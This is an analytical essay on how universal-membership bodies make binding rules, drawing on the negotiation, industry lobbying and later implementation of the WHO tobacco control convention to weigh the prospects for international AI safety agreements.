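# Lessons from health and technical treaty negotiations for universal-membership AI safety agreements

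## How universal-membership bodies make rules

A universal-membership body is an international organisation that any state may join and nearly all have joined. Examples include the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telephone networks, radio frequencies and related technical standards. Governments have used such bodies for decades to agree on rules for tobacco, food, infectious disease and radio frequencies, with mixed results. It is unclear whether one of them could write rules on artificial intelligence (AI) safety that bind its members.

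AI safety rules might require companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report serious incidents to an authority, or keep training runs below an agreed amount of computing power. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are based in very few countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which examines a treaty to cap training compute, assumes that the United States leads, with models about seven months ahead of those of China, the next closest state. A universal body would therefore ask nearly two hundred governments to agree on rules that only a handful would have to carry out. The United Nations already hosts a scientific panel and an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but neither can make rules.

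### Legal forms

The most formal instrument is the treaty, which binds only the states that expressly accept it. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves detailed rules to later protocols or guidelines. Its parties usually meet regularly as a Conference of the Parties (COP) to review and develop it. A protocol is a separate treaty that adds specific duties and binds only the states that ratify it separately. It lets some parties accept obligations that go further than the main treaty, as a guide from SPREP (2025), the Pacific islands' environment organisation, explains. The WHO's 2003 tobacco convention is a framework convention. Burci (2020), in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, describes this form as a compromise between the wish for a binding instrument and the likely refusal of states with strong tobacco interests to accept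 strict duties at once.

Unlike treaties, regulations bind a state unless it opts out. Article 21 of the WHO Constitution lets the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all member states, adopt regulations on a closed list of subjects, including quarantine measures, the naming of diseases and the safety of medicines in international trade. Under Article 22, these regulations bind every member except those that reject them, or file reservations, by a deadline. The International Health Regulations, which govern how states report and respond to outbreaks, rest on this power. When WHO notified governments of a set of amendments to these regulations in 2022, it gave them 18 months to object and warned that any later rejection would have no effect. The amendments took effect on 31 May 2024 for every party except the four that had rejected them, according to WHO (2024). Because silence counts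 as consent, regulations can bind busy or indifferent governments that would stay outside a treaty by doing nothing.

A recommendation is a standard that an international body adopts but that states have no legal duty to follow. International food standards and most of the ITU's technical standards are recommendations. They can still gain legal weight if a national law or a trade agreement refers to them.

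### From adoption to obligation

Adopting a text and being bound by it are separate steps. Article 9 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires all the states drawing up a text to consent to its adoption, except at an international conference, where two thirds of those present and voting suffice. The WHO Constitution also lets the Health Assembly adopt a convention by a two-thirds vote. Negotiators seldom use these majority rules, preferring consensus, in which a text is adopted without a vote because no member formally objects. Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006) reproduces counts from a database of international environmental regimes. The written rules prescribed unanimity or consensus in 47 per cent of cases and a qualified majority in 22 per cent. In practice, states decided by unanimity or consensus in 79 per cent of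 cases and by qualified majority in 8 per cent.

After a treaty is adopted, governments sign it. Signing shows support and obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending. Only ratification commits the state to the treaty's duties, and in many countries it requires a vote in parliament. A treaty usually enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it, and then applies only to those states.

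A state that accepts most of a treaty may try to avoid the rest through a reservation, a formal statement that excludes or changes how a provision applies to that state. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. Allowing them tends to bring in more members, but it also means that members have different duties. The tobacco convention bars reservations.

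States also remain free to stay out, since under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Leaving is harder than never joining, at least legally. Finke notes that a treaty without an exit clause permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* distinguishes making members comply from making states participate. Some coalition should always be able to agree to punish its own members for breaches, but agreement to punish states for staying out is less likely.

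### Why universal bodies might produce weak rules

Critics expect these procedures to yield lowest-common-denominator texts, agreements that ask no more than the least willing member already accepts. The classic statement comes from the political scientist Arild Underdal, who set out a "law of the least ambitious programme" in a 1980 book on fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic. As Hovi and Sprinz reconstruct it, the law rests on these premises:

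1. An international rule needs the consent of every state to which it is meant to apply.
2. Governments are purposive. They judge a proposal by the consequences they expect from it.
3. Each government cares only about its own gains and losses, and takes neither pleasure nor offence at what others get.

Underdal adds the condition that governments consider the proposal purely on its own merits, without trading it against anything else. If all these conditions hold, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Any stricter proposal leaves that party worse off than no agreement, so it refuses. Universal membership worsens the problem because each additional state with a veto can lower this limit but never raise it.

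In 1998 Underdal narrowed the claim to pivotal states, those without which an agreement is not worth having. A small country with no stake in the matter can refuse to join without blocking the agreement. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, entered into force after the United States had repudiated it.

The second source of pessimism concerns what happens after ratification. A group of scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any punishment, and concluded that enforcement matters little. They put most breaches down to vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended technical help, better dispute settlement and more transparency. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) calls these scholars the managerial school and argues that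 their sample was biased. It compares their approach to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes, when an orchestra that has cut its rehearsals can avoid wrong notes by playing easier pieces.

Compliance rates don't show how difficult a treaty is to comply with. That difficulty depends on the treaty's depth, meaning how much it makes states change their behaviour compared with having no treaty. Governments comply easily with a shallow treaty because breaking it would gain them almost nothing. As the required change grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so a deeper treaty needs a heavier penalty to hold it together. In one numerical illustration, two states begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent survives if each state responds to cheating by withdrawing its cooperation for two periods. Permanent withdrawal,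 the heaviest penalty available in the model, supports a cut of at most about 37 per cent.

Downs and colleagues argue that deep cooperation without enforcement is rare, though not impossible, which is a more modest claim than the one they are known for. Later statistical work on whether treaties succeed partly supports it, and the historical record they assemble fits it reasonably well. SALT II, a US–Soviet arms treaty, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting gases came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. Trade rules did become much deeper, but enforcement grew with them. Downs and colleagues concede that some later arms treaties made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system was a large part of the reason.

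Underdal's argument explains why a universal body would adopt a mild text, and the argument from depth explains why good compliance with that text would prove little.

### A worked example

Broad membership has value in itself, and a simple calculation shows when it outweighs strictness. Suppose five states prefer rules of strictness 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and each joins only if the rule is no stricter than it prefers. Assume that a rule affects only activity in member states, so its effect is its strictness multiplied by the share of the regulated activity they host.

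| Strictness of the rule | States that join | Effect if each state hosts 20% | Effect if the least willing state hosts 60% and the others 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all five | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | four | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | three | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 8 | two | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | one | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If the five states host equal shares of the activity, the best result comes from the three keenest states going ahead without the other two. Their club, at strictness 6, achieves 3.6, against 2.0 for the universal rule. If the least willing state hosts 60 per cent of the activity, the universal rule still achieves 2.0, but the best smaller club achieves only 1.8. If the other four states split the remainder equally, the universal rule becomes better once the least willing state's share passes five ninths, or about 56 per cent. The share of the activity that a reluctant state hosts matters more than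 the number of reluctant states.

Counting outsiders as zero is a strong simplification. Some would regulate at home anyway, so a small club would do better than the table shows, but others might attract companies that want to escape the club's rules, which would have the opposite effect.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that side payments can change the reluctant state's position, which the argument assumes is fixed. Underdal accepted that money or political pressure can sometimes shift a government, and Hovi and Sprinz give an example from the European Union (EU). In the 1980s the EU negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants under a unanimity rule, and Britain was the least ambitious member. The other governments compensated Britain's allies until it stood alone, and it then gave way. In the five-state example, a payment that persuades the least willing state to accept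 strictness 4 produces a universal rule with an effect of 4.0, more than any club achieves under either distribution of activity.

With issue linkage, governments no longer weigh a proposal only on its own merits. A government that dislikes a safety rule may accept it as part of a package that contains something it wants. Linkage can also provide the penalties that deep agreements need. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, authorises retaliation against a member that breaks its rules unless all members agree not to. Downs and colleagues report that states had used sanctions only once under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

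Majority voting stops a single state from blocking a decision, but outvoted states can usually decline to be bound. EU talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled while every member had to agree, and an ambitious rule became possible after the EU moved to majority decisions. Several global regimes also vote. The parties to CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, can ban trade in a species by a two-thirds majority. But while a district that loses a vote in a national parliament must still obey the law, a state that loses one in an international body "can simply refuse to sign" (Gilligan 2004, *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*). Voting therefore helps most where a state would lose a great deal by leaving, as in the EU.

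Gilligan also questions the five-state example's assumption that all members follow the same rule. In one of his own examples, five states pollute a shared resource, and one of them prefers twice as much pollution as each of the others. Without a treaty they emit 6 units in total. A treaty among the four cleaner states reduces the total to about 3.5. A treaty among all five reduces it to about 2.2, with the heavy polluter cutting its emissions by only a third and the others cutting theirs by more. Because each state has its own limit, including the reluctant state does not loosen the rule for everyone. Three of the four cleaner states accept a limit of 0.11 units each, compared with 0.33 in the smaller treaty. The fourth, which proposes the treaty and keeps part of the gain for itself, may emit slightly more, 0.51 units instead of 0.47. The model assumes that a treaty takes effect only if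 every invited state accepts, so no state can refuse and still benefit, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. He also agrees that the trade-off between breadth and depth returns when a rule must be identical for everyone to work, as with a shared currency.

The last reply is that states can start with a shallow agreement and deepen it later. Underdal's law describes the making of a first rule, when each government acts alone if they fail to agree. Once a rule exists, it stays in force if states fail to agree on a change, and Hovi and Sprinz point out that the veto then belongs to whoever most wants to keep the rule. In CITES, a third of the votes plus one is enough to keep a species on the banned list. At an EU treaty conference in 1996 and 1997, Britain proposed curbing the European Court of Justice and failed because reducing the court's existing powers required unanimity. But a state content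 with a weak text can use the same veto to block improvements.

There is also disagreement about whether to start with a few states or all of them. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) makes a rational-choice case for starting with a small group and admitting other states over time. If members vote on a single common policy, the early members can adopt a strict one before more sceptical states join. A framework convention instead admits all states from the start and adds stricter duties later. This gradual deepening is probably the most relevant of these approaches for bodies that work by consensus, since it needs neither money nor majority votes at the outset. But it depends on a first text that later meetings can build on, and on a majority procedure or separate protocol that can bypass states content with the original.

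### Three tests

Whether a given rule has escaped the lowest common denominator is hard to judge from its wording alone. Three tests make the judgement easier.

The test of industry influence covers how regulated companies shape a rule through delegations, lobbying, expertise or authorship. Underdal's law does not explain the preference of the least enthusiastic government. A government may be reluctant because its voters are, or because a large employer drafted its position. Companies often hold technical knowledge that officials lack, so their involvement does not by itself make a rule bad. The important question is whether the text moved towards the companies' interests, and how.

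Verification means that someone other than the state itself checks whether the state is meeting its obligations. International Atomic Energy Agency inspections under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty count as verification, but a government's annual report on its own conduct does not. Enforcement means imposing a penalty on a state found to have broken a rule, and a treaty can have either one without the other. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, had trouble with both. As Downs and colleagues recount, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held back its response to the ones it knew about.

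Later strengthening means making a rule stricter, more precise or better checked after its first adoption. Measuring it tests whether shallow agreements deepen as hoped, and requires looking at which states took on the new duties as well as what the new text requires. A protocol strengthens a convention only to the extent that states ratify it, and a non-binding guideline counts for less than an amendment that binds every state that does not object.

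## Negotiating the tobacco convention, 1999 to 2003

For half a century, the World Health Assembly did not use its power to adopt treaties. Instead, it passed resolutions on tobacco, beginning in 1970. Some countries cited these resolutions when passing laws, but many ignored them because they were not binding.

Two health lawyers proposed going further. In 1993 Allyn Taylor argued in a law journal that the WHO should use its legal powers. In 1995 she and Ruth Roemer, who taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the organisation a set of options, recommending a framework convention followed by protocols. Taylor, Roemer and Lariviere (2005), in *Origins of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, recall that some WHO officials resisted at first. The Assembly endorsed the approach in 1996, but little happened until 1998, when Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister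 of Norway, became director-general. She made the treaty one of her main projects and set May 2003 as the deadline for adopting it. A 1999 World Bank report helped her case by finding that some tobacco control measures would both reduce smoking and raise government revenue.

Governments could have taken most of the measures under discussion, such as smoke-free public places and warnings on packets, without a treaty. Burci gives two reasons for negotiating one anyway. An agreed international benchmark would help governments withstand pressure from the tobacco companies, which had grown into a few multinationals and were expanding quickly in developing countries and Eastern Europe. A treaty would also strengthen health ministries in arguments with colleagues elsewhere in government, because they could point to an obligation when they asked for money or political support.

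### From working group to final text

Many governments hesitated to negotiate a kind of instrument that the WHO had never produced. In 1999 the Assembly therefore passed resolution 52.18, which set up two bodies open to all members: a working group to identify the main elements of a treaty and an Intergovernmental Negotiating Body to then negotiate it. The working group met in October 1999 and March 2000 and drafted provisional text, which gave health officials some practice before governments had to commit to anything. This work also led some to expect that several protocols could proceed alongside the convention. In 2000 the Assembly started the formal talks with resolution 53.16 and told negotiators to concentrate on the convention itself.

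Just before the first session, the WHO held its first public hearing. It heard 144 organisations over two days and received 514 written submissions, in which health groups outnumbered the tobacco industry by four to one, according to *Health treaty dilution* (Assunta and Chapman, 2006). Tobacco companies also spoke, and Japan Tobacco rejected the treaty's basic aim of reducing consumption and asked that each government remain free to choose its own rules.

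About 170 states and the European Union took part in at least one of the six sessions, held in Geneva from October 2000 to February 2003. After four sessions, the draft still had almost no agreed provisions. Burci attributes this partly to health officials who were new to treaty talks and would not dilute measures they thought essential. Their opponents replied with weak counterproposals, and the talks stalled. Regional groups, especially the African states and the EU, also arrived with fixed common positions that left little room to negotiate. Shipton, in *Building Effective Coalitions for the Pandemic Accord*, sees an advantage in the same regional structure. Governments friendly to tobacco were in the minority in their regions, so they found it hard to soften regional proposals. The slow pace also left opponents less time to pick apart some of the major topics.

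The chairman broke the deadlock in mid-2002 by circulating his own complete text, which became the only basis for discussion at the last two sessions. Brundtland admitted that it fell short of her hopes but called it a "good starting point". By the end of the sixth session delegates had agreed on a draft, "with the notable exceptions of the United States and Germany", as the Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* put it at the time. Neither country blocked the consensus when the Assembly adopted the convention on 21 May 2003.

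### Four clauses from draft to final text

#### Advertising (Article 13)

The first chair's text, which delegates had in 2000, would have banned advertising aimed at people under 18 and placed "strict restrictions" on the rest. The African and South-East Asian groups wanted a total ban. Japan proposed weaker wording, under which states should "appropriately restrict" advertising and limit sponsorship only by cigarette brands, so that a company could still sponsor events under its own name. Germany and the United States objected that their constitutions protected commercial speech. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* (Weishaar, Collin and colleagues, 2012) found from company files that advertising associations working with the tobacco companies made the same argument.

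The final Article 13 requires each party to introduce a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising within five years, in accordance with its constitution. A party whose constitution rules out such a ban must restrict advertising instead. Burci lists the loss of the total ban among the painful compromises that health officials made to satisfy a few key states. The clause is probably weaker than the median government wanted, if Shipton is right that the states opposing strong controls were the smaller camp. It is still stricter than the first chair's text and much stricter than Japan's proposal. On paper, a government cannot use the exception merely because it dislikes advertising bans, but the convention leaves each government to interpret its own constitution.

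#### Health warnings (Article 11)

Negotiators disagreed about the size of health warnings and whether they should include pictures. The first chair's text would have required a pictogram on every packet. Japan proposed a general warning that "may" rotate and "may" include a picture, leaving both choices to national authorities. Article 11 requires large, clear, rotating warnings, makes pictures optional, and gives parties three years to introduce the warnings. They *should* cover at least half of the main faces of the packet and *shall* cover at least 30 per cent.

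Using both verbs was a compromise between the camps, since "shall" creates a duty while "should" only recommends. The mandatory part was light enough for Japan, which phased in text-only warnings of 30 per cent by June 2005. A Japanese foreign ministry official wrote that the treaty required no new legislation or spending. Japan also got what it had asked for on pictures. The comparison with the median is less clear on size, because the EU had already required 30 per cent on the front of packets in 2001, while many poorer countries had small warnings or none and the minimum was a real increase for them.

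#### Health against trade (Article 2)

Many states wanted Article 2 to say plainly that health protection prevails over economic interests if the convention conflicts with a trade agreement. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco (BAT) saw this threat early and commissioned legal analyses to show that the planned measures would break trade rules. BAT's public affairs firm also offered briefing papers for ministers to use. A joint study by the WHO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) concluded in 2002 that none of the proposals was inherently inconsistent with WTO rules. Russia and Turkey, which the companies had lobbied heavily, rejected giving the convention any precedence over trade agreements.

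The final convention omits the clause. Article 2 instead encourages parties to go further than the convention requires, in accordance with international law, and the preamble refers to the parties' priority of protecting public health. Neither passage settles which treaty prevails in a conflict. Article 27, on disputes, is equally vague, and Burci suspects that this was deliberate, since it steers complaints towards trade and investment tribunals that are more sympathetic to exporters and investors. It is uncertain whether the states that wanted a ranking of treaties formed a majority, but they lost, and trade law stayed as it was, as the least willing governments wanted.

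#### Reservations (Article 30)

The United States wanted the convention to allow reservations, arguing that it could hardly win its legislature's approval if it could not exempt itself from particular provisions. Other delegations replied that they had already conceded a great deal in the substantive articles, and that states should at least accept the whole treaty. The other delegations prevailed, and Article 30 prohibits all reservations.

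The final text of this clause was stricter than the United States, the most powerful reluctant state, could accept. Underdal's law would have predicted a weaker clause if the United States had been pivotal, but it was not, because the convention needed only 40 ratifications to enter into force and could get them without it. The United States signed in May 2004 but never ratified. Mackey, Liang and colleagues were still urging it to do so ten years later in *Call to Action* (2014). Some of its reluctance was unrelated to Article 30, so it is hard to know whether a right to make reservations would have brought it in.

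#### The rest of the treaty

Assunta and Chapman compared the first chair's text with the final one on several other points and found that most moved towards Japan's position.

| Subject | First chair's text | Japan's position | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms such as "light" and "mild" | Ban them | Appropriate measures so that they do not suggest less harm | No misleading labels; these terms "may" count as misleading |
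| Vending machines | Prohibit where minors can reach them | Appropriate measures, as domestic law determines | Not accessible to minors; a total ban is optional |
| Liability of companies | Legislate | Delete | Consider legislating |
| International funding | A voluntary mechanism | Delete | Promote existing channels, as appropriate |

Assunta and Chapman also found that Japan used "appropriate" at least 34 times in its proposals and that the word appears 62 times in the adopted convention. The count is suggestive but crude, since the word is common in treaties and often harmless, and they acknowledge that Japan was not alone in proposing such language. Assunta also chaired the alliance of campaign groups that had lobbied for a strong treaty. Other delegations did resist some loose phrases. When Japan suggested that parties should act only within their means and capabilities, the African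 group warned of a loophole and the South-East Asian group called the wording redundant.

Assunta and Chapman conclude that the convention was far weaker than the first chair's text. Burci thinks the final text vindicated those who had argued for a strong treaty, and Shipton calls it unexpectedly strong, but they are comparing it with an ordinary framework convention. Both comparisons are fair, though the one with the chair's text fits liability and funding much better than advertising, where the first draft was weaker than the final article.

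### How the industry worked on the WHO

In the summer of 1999 an internal report alerted Brundtland to evidence that tobacco companies had tried to block health policies and cut funding for tobacco control inside the United Nations. The evidence came from the companies' own files, millions of pages of which had become public through US lawsuits. She asked four outside experts to investigate, led by Thomas Zeltner, the head of Switzerland's public health office. Their report, WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), usually called the Zeltner report, came out in July of that year, three months before the first negotiating session.

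The experts concluded that the companies had run a well-financed and mostly hidden campaign against the WHO for many years. One major company planned to "contain, neutralize, [and] reorient" its work on tobacco. The methods included:

- hiring former WHO officials, or promising jobs to serving ones, and in some cases paying consultants who held positions at the WHO at the same time;
- pressing other UN bodies, above all the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), to defend the economic importance of tobacco;
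- telling developing countries that tobacco control was a rich-country concern;
- funding scientists who did not disclose the connection.

One case study concerns fungicides used on tobacco. The companies hired a toxicologist, Gaston Vettorazzi, who concealed his tobacco ties while he took part in a 1993 meeting of the joint FAO and WHO panel that reviews pesticides. Another concerns a 1998 study of second-hand smoke by the WHO's cancer research agency. The companies misrepresented the study's results to the press and regulators. A document in the files also described the International Tobacco Growers' Association, supposedly the voice of farmers, as a "front for our third world lobby activities at WHO".

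The inquiry's experts searched only part of the archive, interviewed few people, and could not always tell whether a tactic had worked. They thought it reasonable to believe that the campaign had caused significant harm, but they could not measure the harm. Internet Scout's *tobacco industry strategies to undermine tobacco control activities* noted that the companies mostly did not challenge the findings and replied that they had given up such methods.

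### Lobbying the delegations

That reply was untrue about the convention. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a consultancy advised Philip Morris in 1997 that it could not realistically stop the treaty but could still shape its wording. The consultancy added that later protocols would probably matter more to the company's business than the convention. Weishaar and colleagues, who reviewed more than 4,500 company documents, found that the consultancy also sorted governments into leaders, supporters, swing states and states likely to veto or weaken the text. The companies then concentrated on governments that seemed open to persuasion. BAT's papers repeatedly list Germany, Spain, Turkey and Russia as key countries.

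The companies tried to influence delegations in several ways. They encouraged finance, trade and justice ministries to take an interest in the treaty, so that health officials would have to argue with their own colleagues before they argued with other states. They briefed governments on supposed conflicts between the treaty and national constitutions. Philip Morris presented itself as broadly sympathetic to the treaty while it looked for third parties who could oppose it more aggressively. The growers' association (ITGA) asked for an economic impact assessment, which would have delayed the talks. A BAT manager wrote in 1999 that the company should make sure it was "in the ITGA's driver's seat".

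Japan's tobacco industry hardly needed to lobby, because the government owned two thirds of Japan Tobacco until March 2002 and half of it afterwards. Japan's delegation grew from 7 people at the first session to 20 at the last, the largest of any country. Health officials made up most of it early on, but by the end the finance ministry, which has influence over the company, had as many representatives as the health ministry. Japan's proposals closely followed what Japan Tobacco had asked for at the public hearing. This shows that the company and the government wanted the same things, but not which of them decided Japan's position.

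China National Tobacco Corporation allegedly dictated the Chinese version of the treaty and softened it in dozens of places, according to an investigation by the news outlet The Examination, summarised in the National Committee Against Smoking's *China Tobacco allegedly altered Chinese translation of Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2023). If true, this would matter legally as well as politically, because the Chinese text is one of six equally authentic versions.

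The effect of the companies' lobbying remains disputed. Weishaar and colleagues found signs that it had worsened disagreements between delegations, and they concluded that the companies had some success in turning ministries against one another. But they judge that the companies' arguments may not have substantially undermined the convention. Researchers have fewer internal documents from the negotiating years than from earlier decades, so they could easily have missed successful lobbying in the last sessions, when delegates settled most of the wording.

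### Article 5.3

The exposure of these campaigns changed how delegates treated the companies. In most regulatory talks, governments regard the regulated industry as an interested party with a right to be heard. The Zeltner report gave them grounds to regard the tobacco industry as an opponent that had infiltrated WHO. In 2001 the Assembly passed resolution 54.18, on transparency, which urged governments to watch for links between the industry and members of their own delegations. A later WHO report on industry interference lists the resolution immediately after the inquiry. Many of the organisations that had testified in 2000 also wanted the companies kept out of the negotiations.

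Article 5.3 turned this distrust into a treaty obligation. When drawing up and carrying out tobacco control policies, parties must protect them from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests" in line with national law, a qualification that gives governments some room to do less. The article does not explain what protecting a policy involves. For example, it does not forbid meetings with companies or say how a government that owns a cigarette maker should treat it. Guidelines adopted in 2008 filled in much of this.

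Even so, Article 5.3 was unusual. Burci describes it as a strong political statement against an entire industry, which the treaty shuts out of any direct part in running the convention. It addresses a problem that ordinary lobbying rules miss, because it applies not only to health officials but also to the finance and trade ministries that the companies had tried to bring into the talks.

### Did excluding the industry make the difference?

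The tobacco industry was never completely excluded from the negotiations, so the common claim among campaigners that its exclusion made the convention succeed is only partly right. Companies could not take part as negotiators, but they testified at the hearing and lobbied governments throughout, and according to Shipton some states included tobacco company representatives in their delegations. The International Organization for Standardization, a private body that sets technical standards, sent a former employee of Imperial Tobacco as its representative. The states that gave the industry the most access, such as Japan, also pushed for some of the weakest wording, which suggests that exclusion helped. But those states also had the most tobacco revenue to protect and might have taken the same position without company advisers.

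The agreed science on smoking is another possible explanation. By 2000 no delegate seriously disputed that smoking kills, which gave negotiators a common starting point even where evidence about particular measures was mixed. Shipton points out that when they wrote Article 13, studies still disagreed about whether advertising bans reduced smoking, yet the article is one of the more detailed in the treaty. But scientists had understood the main health effects for decades, during which the Assembly had produced only non-binding resolutions. The science can therefore explain why a treaty was possible, but it hardly explains the timing.

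American litigation fits the timing better. The lawsuits made the companies' documents public in the 1990s, which made the Zeltner inquiry possible. The inquiry then made it embarrassing to side openly with the companies just as formal talks opened. Litigation also supplied the idea behind the liability article, although little of that idea survived. If this account is right, the industry was excluded largely because its private files had become public, and excluding it would otherwise have been much harder to justify.

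The negotiations were also easier because no government's security or technological position depended on cigarettes, and health ministries did not need the companies' help to ban advertising or print warnings. A country that bans advertising gets most of the benefit at home whatever its neighbours do, so it has little reason to cheat or to wait for others. Tobacco did matter for public revenue and for farmers. Negotiators met the farming countries' concerns by concentrating on demand for tobacco rather than its supply, and the World Bank's work on taxes eased finance ministries' fears about revenue. Money still explains much of the resistance, as in China, where the state tobacco company brought the central government $213 billion in profits and taxes in 2022, according to The Examination's *How a tobacco giant changed a global anti-tobacco treaty*.

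Civil society groups gave governments help that many delegations needed. By Shipton's count, between 34 and 39 per cent of delegations came to the sessions without a lawyer or a diplomat experienced in treaty-making. A coalition of about 500 organisations gave them seminars, technical briefings and suggested wording, and monitored the industry for them. Campaigners also handed out "Dirty Ashtray" awards for weak positions, and Japan won the most. In March 2002 one group placed Japan in an "axis of evil", and a former health ministry official told Assunta that this shocked Japanese officials. Japan kept asking for looser wording, and at the last session it still wanted the liability article removed. Yet in June 2004 it became one of the first 20 countries to ratify. The shaming probably did more to bring Japan into the treaty than to change what it would accept in the text.

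## The tobacco convention since its adoption

The convention entered into force on 27 February 2005, and governments joined it quickly. By November 2025 it had 183 parties with about 90 per cent of the world's population, according to *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment, liability* (2025), a summary from PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas. The main countries outside it are the United States and Indonesia, both among the five countries that consume the most cigarettes. The convention offers few ways to check whether its parties have controlled tobacco as they promised.

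### Reports without inspections

Article 21 requires each party to report periodically on the measures it has taken, the obstacles it has met and the aid it has given or received. In 2010 the COP decided to require a report every two years, starting in 2012, as *Network analysis of global tobacco control collaboration* notes. Officials fill in a questionnaire, and the convention's secretariat puts the answers in a public database. WHO states there that it publishes the reports exactly as governments submit them and does not check them against other sources. If a health ministry reports a complete advertising ban that shopkeepers ignore, nobody at the secretariat is responsible for detecting the discrepancy. The reports help researchers and campaigners compare countries, but they do not verify compliance.

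*Implementation Review Mechanism* (WHO FCTC Secretariat, 2023) describes a trial that is the closest the parties have come to verification. Twenty-five parties volunteered and the secretariat chose 12, two from each WHO region. Over 18 months from May 2019, nine experts compared the governments' reports with research papers, civil society reports and other public documents, and questioned officials where they could. The original design included visits to four countries, but the experts decided they did not need them, and the COVID-19 pandemic would have ruled them out anyway. The experts judged the parties by the COP's guidelines and found that none of the 12 fully complied with Article 5.3, on protecting policy from the tobacco industry, or with Article 6, on taxes. Governments that volunteer for a review are likely to be among the more diligent, so the average party probably does worse.

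The secretariat then proposed a permanent review that would be much less strict than an audit. Only parties that volunteered would take part, each would normally appoint one of the reviewers, and the reviewers could give only non-binding advice. The secretariat prepared the plan for the COP's 2021 session and resubmitted it unchanged in 2023.

The convention also has no penalties. Under Article 27, parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and a state may declare that it accepts binding arbitration if these fail. The lack of penalties matters less than it would in an arms treaty, since a country that neglects tobacco control mostly harms its own citizens, and its neighbours have little reason to complain. But a government can ratify for the sake of its reputation and then do very little.

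### Guidelines stricter than the treaty

The parties have never amended the convention's text. They have made its obligations more precise mainly through guidelines, which Article 7 requires the COP to propose for several of the articles on reducing demand. The COP adopted guidelines on smoke-free places in 2007 and on Articles 5.3, 11 and 13 in 2008, and later added others, including one on taxes. The guidelines are recommendations, and some go far beyond what the articles require.

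| Subject | Convention | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-free places (Article 8) | Effective measures against smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places | Complete smoking bans within five years of joining; separate smoking rooms and ventilation do not suffice |
| Health warnings (Article 11) | At least 30 per cent of the main faces of the packet; pictures optional | More than half, and as much as possible, with pictures; consider plain packaging |
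| Advertising (Article 13) | Comprehensive ban within five years, if the constitution allows it | Extend the ban to shop displays, vending machines and publicity about companies' good works; consider plain packaging |
| Industry interference (Article 5.3) | Protect policy from the industry's vested interests | Meet companies only when strictly necessary, and openly; refuse partnerships; keep company staff off delegations to the COP |

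The guidelines expanded Article 5.3, a single sentence, into a detailed code. Governments should require tobacco companies to report their lobbying, political contributions and marketing spending, and should keep people who work for the industry off government committees, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). A government that owns a cigarette maker should not let the investment stop it from carrying out the convention.

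Delegates could agree on strict guidelines partly because the guidelines were not binding. A government that disliked them could let them pass without changing its own law. The United States, which had resisted an advertising ban during the treaty negotiations, had no vote because it was not a party.

Many governments moved towards the guidelines. *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) uses the WHO's grades for national measures in 126 countries. The top grade is roughly what the guidelines ask for. Between 2007 and 2014, top-grade health warnings spread from 7 countries to 32, and top-grade smoke-free laws from 7 to 35. Top-grade advertising bans spread more slowly, from 4 countries to 16. In 2014, 51 of the 126 countries still had none of the five measures studied at the top grade, and only one had all five.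 These counts cannot show how many governments would have passed the same laws without the convention, but the paper cites earlier research that credits the convention with speeding up advertising bans, smoke-free laws and packet warnings.

### The protocol on illicit trade

The parties have so far added one protocol to the convention, the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products. It deals with smuggling and illegal manufacture, which let smokers avoid the taxes that the convention encourages. Delegates adopted it in Seoul in November 2012, and it entered into force almost six years later, on 25 September 2018, after reaching the required 40 ratifications.

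WHO's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* requires each party to license anyone who makes, imports or exports tobacco products or the machines that make them. Companies must check who their customers are and whether the quantities they sell match demand in the intended market. The tracking system in Article 8 works as follows:

1. Each party requires a unique code or stamp that cannot be removed on every pack and on the outer packaging. The deadline is five years after joining for cigarettes and ten years for other tobacco products.
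2. The code contains or links to a record of when, where and on which machine the factory made the product, and where the manufacturer means it to be sold.
3. The record also names the first customer that is independent of the manufacturer, with the invoice and payment details. It then covers warehousing, shipping and any later buyers whose identity is known.
4. The party's own authorities control the system and have access to the records. They may not delegate these tasks to the tobacco industry.
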